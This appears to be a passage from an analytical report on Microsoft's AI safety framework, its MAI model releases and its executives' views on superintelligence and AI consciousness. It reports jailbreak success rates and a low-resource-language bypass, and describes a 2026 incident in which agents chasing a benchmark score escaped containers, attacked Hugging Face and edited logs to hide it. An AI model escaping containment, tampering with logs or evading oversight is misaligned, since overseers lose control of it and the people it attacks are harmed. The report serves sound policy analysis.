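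Microsoft may also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including models that anyone can download. This makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equivalent is freely available. Over time, though, each company's releases raise the baseline for everyone else's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

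Each model then receives a score of low, medium, high or critical for each capability, before any safeguards. The scale for advanced autonomy is as follows:

| Level | What the model can do | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Complete a few basic tasks, including software work that would take a person under an hour | Allowed under Microsoft's ordinary AI rules |
| Medium | Complete more complex tasks alone, including software work worth a few hours of human labour, but with human help when complex errors arise or its operating environment changes | Allowed under Microsoft's ordinary AI rules |
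| High | Complete a range of general tasks worth several days of human labour and correct complex errors, or do the vast majority of coding tasks alone at the level of human experts | Only after further review and safeguards |
| Critical | Automate the whole process of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly accelerating it | Only after further review and safeguards |

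Evaluators can measure how many hours or days a model can work unaided, but the high band is very broad. A model that could work unaided for months but could not run an entire AI research programme would get the same score as one that could do so for several days.

The weapons scale depends more on judgement. A model scores medium if it gives an expert "some assistance" with a known CBRN threat, and high if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with only a general science education. Microsoft does not quantify either phrase.

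### Safeguards, approval and the promise to pause

Every model that Microsoft screens gets baseline security. Models with a high score also get protection against insiders and most cybercrime groups. Microsoft encrypts these models' weights (the numbers that training produces), restricts who can access them, and has testers try to steal them. It does not promise that these measures would stop a government's hackers. Microsoft has not yet settled the requirements for models with a critical score, but they will "likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network.

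The safety measures include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, documenting its limits, monitoring for abuse and releasing it first to trusted users. Microsoft then retests the model, and its score must fall to low or medium. These measures suit capabilities that people might misuse, but they fit advanced autonomy less well because a model that can automate AI research keeps that ability even if it reliably refuses questions about weapons.

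The staff responsible send the results and a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or to their delegates. In the recommendation, staff must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The executives judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find the model's full capabilities, and they make the final decision. Internal auditors and Microsoft's board oversee the process, but neither has to approve a release. Unlike the Deployment Safety Board, this process does not include a second company.

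Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause both development and deployment until better safeguards exist. This is a strong promise because it covers training as well as release. But Microsoft itself decides what counts as sufficient, and it would bear the cost of a pause.

Microsoft has set no thresholds for loss of control or harmful manipulation. It is still researching how to test models for these risks before deployment and how much risk to accept. A high score triggers stronger safeguards, but without thresholds no test result can produce one. Microsoft does ban customers from using its AI services to manipulate people, but such a ban cannot address a model that resists its operators. Other developers have similar gaps. Stelling and colleagues found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry.

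The framework covers models from OpenAI and other developers only after substantial fine-tuning. When Microsoft does not know how much computing power went into the original model, it sets the threshold for such fine-tuning at one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Most of the frontier models Microsoft sells therefore reach customers without a score under its framework. For these models, Microsoft relies on the developers' assessments and its own reviews of the finished products.

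### Outside grades and the case for flexibility

Stelling and colleagues, then working at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not due only to an impossible standard.

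Microsoft scored 25% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, because its framework mentioned a related role without describing it in detail. Anthropic scored 75%, and the median score was zero. These grades measure written commitments rather than whether companies keep them. They predate Microsoft's 2026 revision, which did not change who makes the final decision.

Microsoft did loosen some other commitments. It had promised to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months, but now repeats it only when a deployed model's risk profile materially changes. It also reviews the framework every twelve months instead of every six. In the change log, Microsoft attributes these changes to industry standards and regulation, but does not explain why it removed a reference to automated monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering.

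Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while the science of evaluating frontier models is still young. This argument has considerable merit, since a precise threshold tied to one benchmark could be obsolete within a year, and Microsoft's own computing threshold lasted only a year. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic, but point out that it leaves outsiders little to assess before something goes wrong.

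Publishing the results would answer much of that objection, since people could see how Microsoft used its discretion. The framework commits the company to sharing a model's risk classification and relevant evaluations publicly, while taking care with details that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive.

### MAI-Thinking-1 and the compute thresholds

Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI on its own since October 2025. On 2 June 2026, its Microsoft AI division released MAI-Thinking-1, a text-only reasoning model it had trained from scratch. At first, only selected customers could use it. The model became available in public preview on 12 August, the date Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives for its entry to the EU market.

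Whether the model counts as a frontier model in law depends mainly on how much computing went into it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or fragment of text. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them on any one token, so the estimate for pre-training is:

6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

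Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, confirms that the model has 34.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, plus 3.55 trillion tokens of "mid-training" focused on science, mathematics and code. These figures put its total training compute at about 7.0 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is 70% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 7% of California's 10^26.

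Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards, adds more compute. It would have to add over 40% to the earlier total to take the model past the EU threshold. That is possible, since Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job ran on 4,864 chips, compared with about 8,000 for pre-training. MAI-Thinking-1 is probably below the EU threshold, though not by a wide margin, and almost certainly far below California's.

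If so, Microsoft may not have had to screen the model. The model also trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, scoring 52.8% against 57.7%.

### Training against two kinds of mistake

Microsoft wanted MAI Thinking 1 to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) argues that a model that refuses legitimate requests in the name of safety is not truly serving people.

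Its developers collected harmful prompts, which called for a full or partial refusal, and borderline prompts, which touched on a sensitive subject but deserved an answer. A parent's question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix would be borderline. AI judges scored each response on whether it followed Microsoft's policy, helped or refused to the expected degree, and had the right tone. A separate reward model estimated how highly people would rate the response.

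Averaging these scores did not work, because a harmful answer can be well written. The developers found that 87.8% of responses that broke the policy had received at least 3 out of 5 from the reward model. They therefore changed the reward so that any response that breaks the policy gets the minimum, however helpful or polite it is. A needless refusal complies with the policy but loses marks for failing to help.

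Microsoft AI reports a better balance between safety and helpfulness than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight categories of harm, including CBRN and self-harm. It also tried about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, with these success rates for the attacker:

| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simple change to the request | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
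| Several changes combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Attack that adapts or runs over several turns | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 resisted attacks about as well as its competitors, whose results included the effects of their providers' safety filters. But more than a quarter of the most sophisticated attacks worked, so refusal training alone would be a weak safeguard for a model with a high risk score.

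Human testers ran over 2,170 scenarios during development, each lasting five to ten turns. In the categories Microsoft prioritized, the attack success rate fell by about 22% between the early tests and the final candidate. Microsoft's independent AI Red Team and outside contractors also tested the model and found that in Yoruba, Khmer and four other languages it would produce material that it reliably refused to produce in English. More training in those languages closed much, but not all, of the gap.

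The internal testers did not cover agentic tool use, although Microsoft promotes the model for agentic coding. Structured tests of dangerous capabilities, including how much the model would help an attacker, were also "out of scope for this release".

### The missing risk classifications

A deeper assessment would require those tests, so MAI-Thinking-1 probably never had one. The report's safety sections give no risk level, and neither does Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, published in June. The model card refers readers to the technical report for safety and leaves several fields blank, including training time and the acceptable use policy.

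A later catalogue entry, Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), is more useful because it warns that Microsoft has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted content without human oversight or technical controls, but it still gives no classification. Medium seems the most likely score on the autonomy scale, since the model fails almost half of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but that is a guess from one benchmark.

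Microsoft may not have broken a promise, since it had no classification to publish if the model fell outside the framework. Microsoft could have said so in a sentence on the model card. Customers cannot tell whether Microsoft screened the model and cleared it, never had to screen it, or classified it and kept the result private.

In July 2026 Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model that finds and repairs security flaws in software. According to Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), it is derived from a coding model that was itself derived from MAI-Thinking-1. These skills can also help attackers, so Microsoft limited access to approved customers of its MDASH security system.

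Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes much more thorough testing. The AI Red Team used an isolated network to measure the model's ability to write malware, find flaws in critical infrastructure and build complete attacks. An automated system drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations, and security experts tried to elicit the model's full abilities by hand. An independent assessor found no critical problems.

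The model scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working attacks. Microsoft ran the benchmark on the release version, after safety training, so some of the zeros may reflect refusals rather than inability. Microsoft had plenty of evidence for placing the model on its cyber scale, but the card gives no risk level.

Scoring this model alone would also have missed part of the risk. MDASH passes the hardest cases to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*. The framework scores models one at a time and would not cover GPT-5.4 unless Microsoft had substantially fine-tuned it.

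On 17 November 2026, Microsoft released seven more MAI models and promoted them mostly as cheap for their quality. *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) describes Microsoft as betting that software teams need affordable models more than they need frontier performance in every job. MAI Code 2, for example, has 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, by Microsoft's figures.

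A threshold based on training compute is most likely to miss a model like MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which is small and cheap but outperforms a much larger one at finding security flaws. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that the model beats GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at under 2% of the cost per task. Microsoft planned to offer its new cyber model to a small group of customers first, according to 凤凰网's *微软发布自研编程AI模型MAI Code 2，正面挑战OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that preventing AI from taking harmful actions was now his top priority.

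## Microsoft's positions on regulation and superintelligence

Microsoft makes the final decision itself under both its product reviews and its Frontier Governance Framework. In 2023 it told governments that companies should not have that much discretion, and asked for a regulator that could license the most capable models. Since then it has signed several voluntary agreements, and its leaders have taken strong public positions on superintelligence, but its request for licensing has become less prominent.

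### The 2023 blueprint

Brad Smith launched Microsoft's proposals in Washington on 25 May 2023, about two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) sets out five:

1. Governments should build on existing safety frameworks, especially the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. American agencies should buy AI for critical decisions only from vendors that attest to following it.
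2. The law should require "safety brakes" in AI systems that control critical infrastructure.
3. Legal duties should follow the layers of the technology. Existing law would mostly cover applications, while new licences would cover highly capable models and the data centres that run them.
4. Companies should be more open about their AI, for example through a public register of high-risk systems, and academics and nonprofits should get more access to computing power.
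5. Governments and companies should work together to use AI on social problems.

A government would first decide which AI systems need safety brakes. Microsoft suggested starting with systems that act at least partly on their own, affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, and could cause large-scale harm. Software that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid would qualify, but a chatbot that answers the electricity company's customers would not.

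The developer of the grid software would have to build in a way to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The operator would test it where it was going to be used, and keep testing it afterwards. The software could run only in a licensed data centre, whose operator would have a separate way to intervene if the software's own controls failed.

Microsoft compares a safety brake for AI to the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854 by cutting the cable above a crowd. The comparison leaves out that a power grid, unlike a stopped elevator, may be unsafe when it suddenly loses its controller. The brake therefore works only if human operators or a simpler automatic system can take over at once. Microsoft insists that people must stay in control but says little about this handover.

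Microsoft considered whether an AI system more capable than people could work around its safety brakes. It cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which had found GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude unable to evade human oversight. Those tests covered only the models of 2023, and Microsoft accepted that research on the question had to continue.

### Licences and what a cloud provider would have to know

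Under the licensing proposal, a developer would need permission to develop or deploy a "highly capable" model. Microsoft wanted to start with a threshold based on training compute and soon replace it with one based on capabilities, because it expected the link between compute and capabilities to weaken. Its own framework has since moved the other way, from expected capabilities towards compute alone.

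A new company would notify the regulator before training such a model. The company would assess the model for dangerous capabilities, have internal and outside experts test it, and pass several checkpoints before release. The regulator would limit deployment according to the remaining risk, and the company would have to keep monitoring the model afterwards.

The company would also have to use a licensed data centre. To get a licence, the operator would need to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and perhaps show that it complied with export controls. Microsoft borrowed the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to verify its customers' identities, assess their risk and monitor their transactions for signs of crime.

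A cloud provider such as Azure would need to know who was using a powerful model, at least for sensitive uses. It could help check that a developer held the right licences, and might have to report any customer whose use of computing power looked like a large training run. Microsoft left open which company would collect and keep the customer data when a developer, an application provider and a cloud operator were all involved.

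### Would licences protect incumbents?

The usual objection to licensing is that only large companies can afford to comply. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued in 2023 that big technology companies were using fears of extinction to promote burdensome licensing that would hurt open-source competitors. Microsoft was especially open to this charge because it rents out data centres and was proposing that powerful models should run only in licensed ones.

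Microsoft partly answered objections to licensing. Licences would cover only a few of the most advanced models. Developers could choose among several licensed cloud providers, or build their own infrastructure and apply for a licence themselves.

These answers protect a small company that builds applications or modest models. They do much less for a company trying to become a frontier developer, which the licence would burden. They also leave open how anyone could release a highly capable model with open weights, since people who download a model can run it outside licensed data centres. Microsoft also offered to help governments set the threshold, which would have given an incumbent a say in which competitors needed a licence. These problems do not make licensing a bad idea, but it would harm competition, and Microsoft did not say how much harm it would accept.

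### From licences to voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023, Microsoft and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Microsoft (2023) promised that before it released any new, highly capable model it had trained itself, independent experts would attack the model to test it. The tests would cover dangerous capabilities, and it would share summarised results with "key stakeholders".

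Microsoft AI released MAI-Thinking-1 without structured tests of dangerous capabilities. Unless outside experts ran these tests privately, Microsoft seems to have fallen short of that promise. It would be hard for Microsoft to argue that the model was not capable enough for the promise to apply, because the White House commitments covered models more powerful than those of mid-2023, such as GPT-4.

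Microsoft has done better on some of its additional pledges. In the blueprint, it promised an annual report on how it manages AI and has published one every year since 2024. It also promised to adopt the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework, whose terms it now uses in its product reviews.

Five days after the White House event, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Its members share research and agree on safety practices, but the forum cannot stop any of them from releasing a model. Smith still wanted something stronger. That September he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he supported a bipartisan plan for an independent licensing body, but Congress did not enact the plan.

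By May 2025, when Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee about competition with China, his emphasis had shifted to electricity, skilled workers, research funding and the export of American technology. He had already criticised a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that capped the number of advanced AI chips most countries could buy. He wanted to drop the caps, which also limited where Microsoft could build data centres, but keep the security requirements for data centres that housed the chips. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May.

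Microsoft opposed a limit on how much it could sell, but in both 2023 and 2025 it supported security standards for data centres, which a large cloud company can meet.

Microsoft's record on other laws is similarly mixed. Its *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* describes the company as an early supporter of European regulation. But *Time* reported in June 2023 that Microsoft had lobbied EU officials to put the AI Act's strictest duties on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, rather than on those that build general-purpose models. In the United States, the *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. By February 2026, Microsoft was adjusting its Frontier Governance Framework to new laws in California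 and New York.

Microsoft no longer appears to be pressing for licences. Satya Nadella now supports outside evaluators, independent audits and industry standards, none of which would require developers to get a government's permission before releasing a model. Microsoft's interests have also changed since 2023, when it depended on OpenAI for its most capable models. It now trains large models itself and would need the licences it once proposed.

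### What the EU code requires

Microsoft signed the GPAI Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models, at the end of July 2025. MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) describes the code as a tool for complying with AI Act duties that took effect on 2 August. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

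The European Commission generally treats a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. If MAI-Image-1, an image generator that Microsoft AI announced in October 2025, exceeded that threshold, Microsoft would have to document how it built the model, give the documents to regulators on request, and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. Microsoft would also need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, like the one for MAI-Thinking-1. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft signs up for European Union’s AI code of conduct* (2025) highlights these last two duties.

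The code's safety chapter would probably not apply, because it covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times higher. Under the code, the public would therefore learn something about where an image model's training pictures came from, but the code would not require the sort of testing that might have caught the violent and sexualised pictures Shane Jones found in Copilot Designer. Microsoft describes its safety work on MAI-Image-1 in a case study in its own transparency report.

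For a model above the higher threshold, signatories must assess severe risks, report serious incidents and send the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time they release the model. These requirements are the closest Microsoft has come to the regime it proposed in 2023, except that it does not have to wait for approval.

### "Humanist superintelligence"

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman announced a team at Microsoft AI to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. He told Bloomberg (2025) that the industry uses "superintelligence" for a system that can learn any new task and outperform all humans combined at everything. He would rather build systems that keep serving people's interests, and favours systems designed for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis.

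Suleyman is most worried about a system that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts with complete autonomy. He told The National (2025) that such a system looked impossible to control and that developers should have to prove they can contain what they build.

He also told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us", and called this a novel position in the industry. But the companies that made the Seoul commitments had already promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks within their own limits.

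Keeping a system specialised would remove some dangers, because a diagnostic tool that cannot send email or write code has few ways to cause harm outside its task. It is unclear how far Microsoft can take this approach, because its strongest models so far are general and much of their commercial value comes from working with little supervision.

### The dispute with Anthropic over consciousness

Suleyman raised a second concern in an August 2025 essay on "seemingly conscious AI". He argued that developers could soon build a system that speaks fluently, has a personality and a long memory, and claims to have feelings. Many people would then believe it was conscious and campaign for its rights, whether or not it felt anything. He wanted companies to avoid making AI seem conscious, and Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy takes the same approach.

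Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, used this argument against Anthropic. The company trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Suleyman calls this circular, because Anthropic teaches Claude to express uncertainty about its inner life and may then treat what Claude says as a sign that it has one. He also thinks that encouraging Claude to use its own judgement and be curious about its existence makes it imitate a person. He argues that consciousness probably depends on biology, since it seems to have evolved to keep living things alive.

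Anthropic has a good answer to the charge of circularity. It acknowledges in the constitution that training contaminates what Claude says about consciousness, and it does not treat those statements as evidence. It argues for caution because what produces consciousness is unknown. Suleyman admits that the science is unsettled, which is hard to reconcile with his flat assertion that AI systems are not conscious. Many philosophers think that the right organisation could produce consciousness in any material, and neither side can yet prove the other wrong.

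Suleyman's argument about control does not depend on settling this. He cites a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise their score on a benchmark, escaped their containers. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and edited their logs to hide what they had done. He asks how much worse this might have been if the agents had also believed that people were violating their rights.

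It might well have been worse, but by his own account the agents did all this in pursuit of a score, so a system does not need to believe it is conscious to escape control. The incident also makes Microsoft's 2023 reassurance out of date, because that relied on tests showing that models could not evade human oversight. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. The most important safety question is whether that training would hold in a far more capable model, which the dispute over consciousness does not resolve.

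Suleyman also made this argument to the BBC, warning that companies could be "seeding a new silicon species" that would compete with people for resources, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic*. Microsoft's commercial interests complicate his criticism, since the company is an investor in Anthropic and sells Claude, while his own division builds competing models.

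### Slowing down, or stopping

Three days before that essay appeared, Nadella responded to a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for developers to slow down. Amodei argued that AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and that the Hugging Face incident showed capabilities were advancing faster than safety work. Nadella said AI was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control. He supported "deliberate pacing" and "embedded evaluators", independent assessors who would work more closely with developers on safety tests, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *2026年9月AI巨头呼吁为前沿AI发展减速 微软发布《Humanist AI Code of Conduct》* (2026).

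Nadella did not say which of Microsoft's own projects would slow down. Much of his reply concerned who should hold power over AI. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reports that he wanted wider access to the technology, governance by more than a few companies, and control for customers over their own data. Huxiu sees this as a business strategy as well as a safety position, because banks and hospitals that use AI agents will need permissions, logs and ways to shut the agents down, and Microsoft hopes to sell these controls.

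Nadella has also argued that people should trust controls outside the model, including tamper-proof logs and independent audits, according to Free Press Journal's *'Trust The Model The Least'*. This is sound advice given how the Hugging Face agents behaved, although Microsoft's trouble with Copilot's audit log shows that outside controls can fail too.

On 14 September Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the 37-page document would guide model development in 2027 and beyond. Under the draft, a model must let people interrupt it, correct it or shut it down, and must not expand its own goals. Microsoft says it will accept somewhat less general and autonomous models to keep control of them. Models must not imitate consciousness or encourage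 emotional dependence, and should direct users who need human support to other people.

Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Microsoft therefore also plans to shape its models' character with a written document, so his point about circularity applies to Microsoft too. If Microsoft trains a model never to appear conscious, the model's denials will be no better evidence about its inner life than Claude's doubts are.

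In late November Amodei rejected a report that he wanted people to surrender decisions to AI, and accused rival chief executives of relying on slogans. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman sided with him. But on 30 November Suleyman went further than Amodei on stopping development. "If we can't align it, we should not build it," he told the news site Axios, and in that case "we should stop entirely". Amodei considers a halt "infeasible" and wants to go slowly enough to manage the dangers, according to *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it* (International Business Times, 2026).

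Suleyman's position is clearer, but it depends on knowing when a system cannot be aligned. Microsoft has not said what evidence would settle that, and its Frontier Governance Framework still has no threshold for loss of control. Amodei's objection is also serious, because a company that stops alone may leave AI development to less careful developers. Suleyman's position would require other companies, or governments, to stop as well, and Microsoft has not proposed a law that would make them.

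### What Microsoft has to obey

The AI Act is the strongest constraint described here, because the Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The White House commitments carry no penalty of their own, and the Frontier Governance Framework is a company policy that Microsoft has already revised once. American regulators can sue a company for deceiving the public about its practices, but they would struggle to build a case on a phrase as vague as "under human control".

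The code of conduct could become more useful than the speeches, because outsiders can test whether a model resists shutdown or claims to have feelings. It is still a draft and covers only the models that Microsoft AI builds, so Microsoft could comply fully and still sell customers an OpenAI or Anthropic model that breaks the code's rules.
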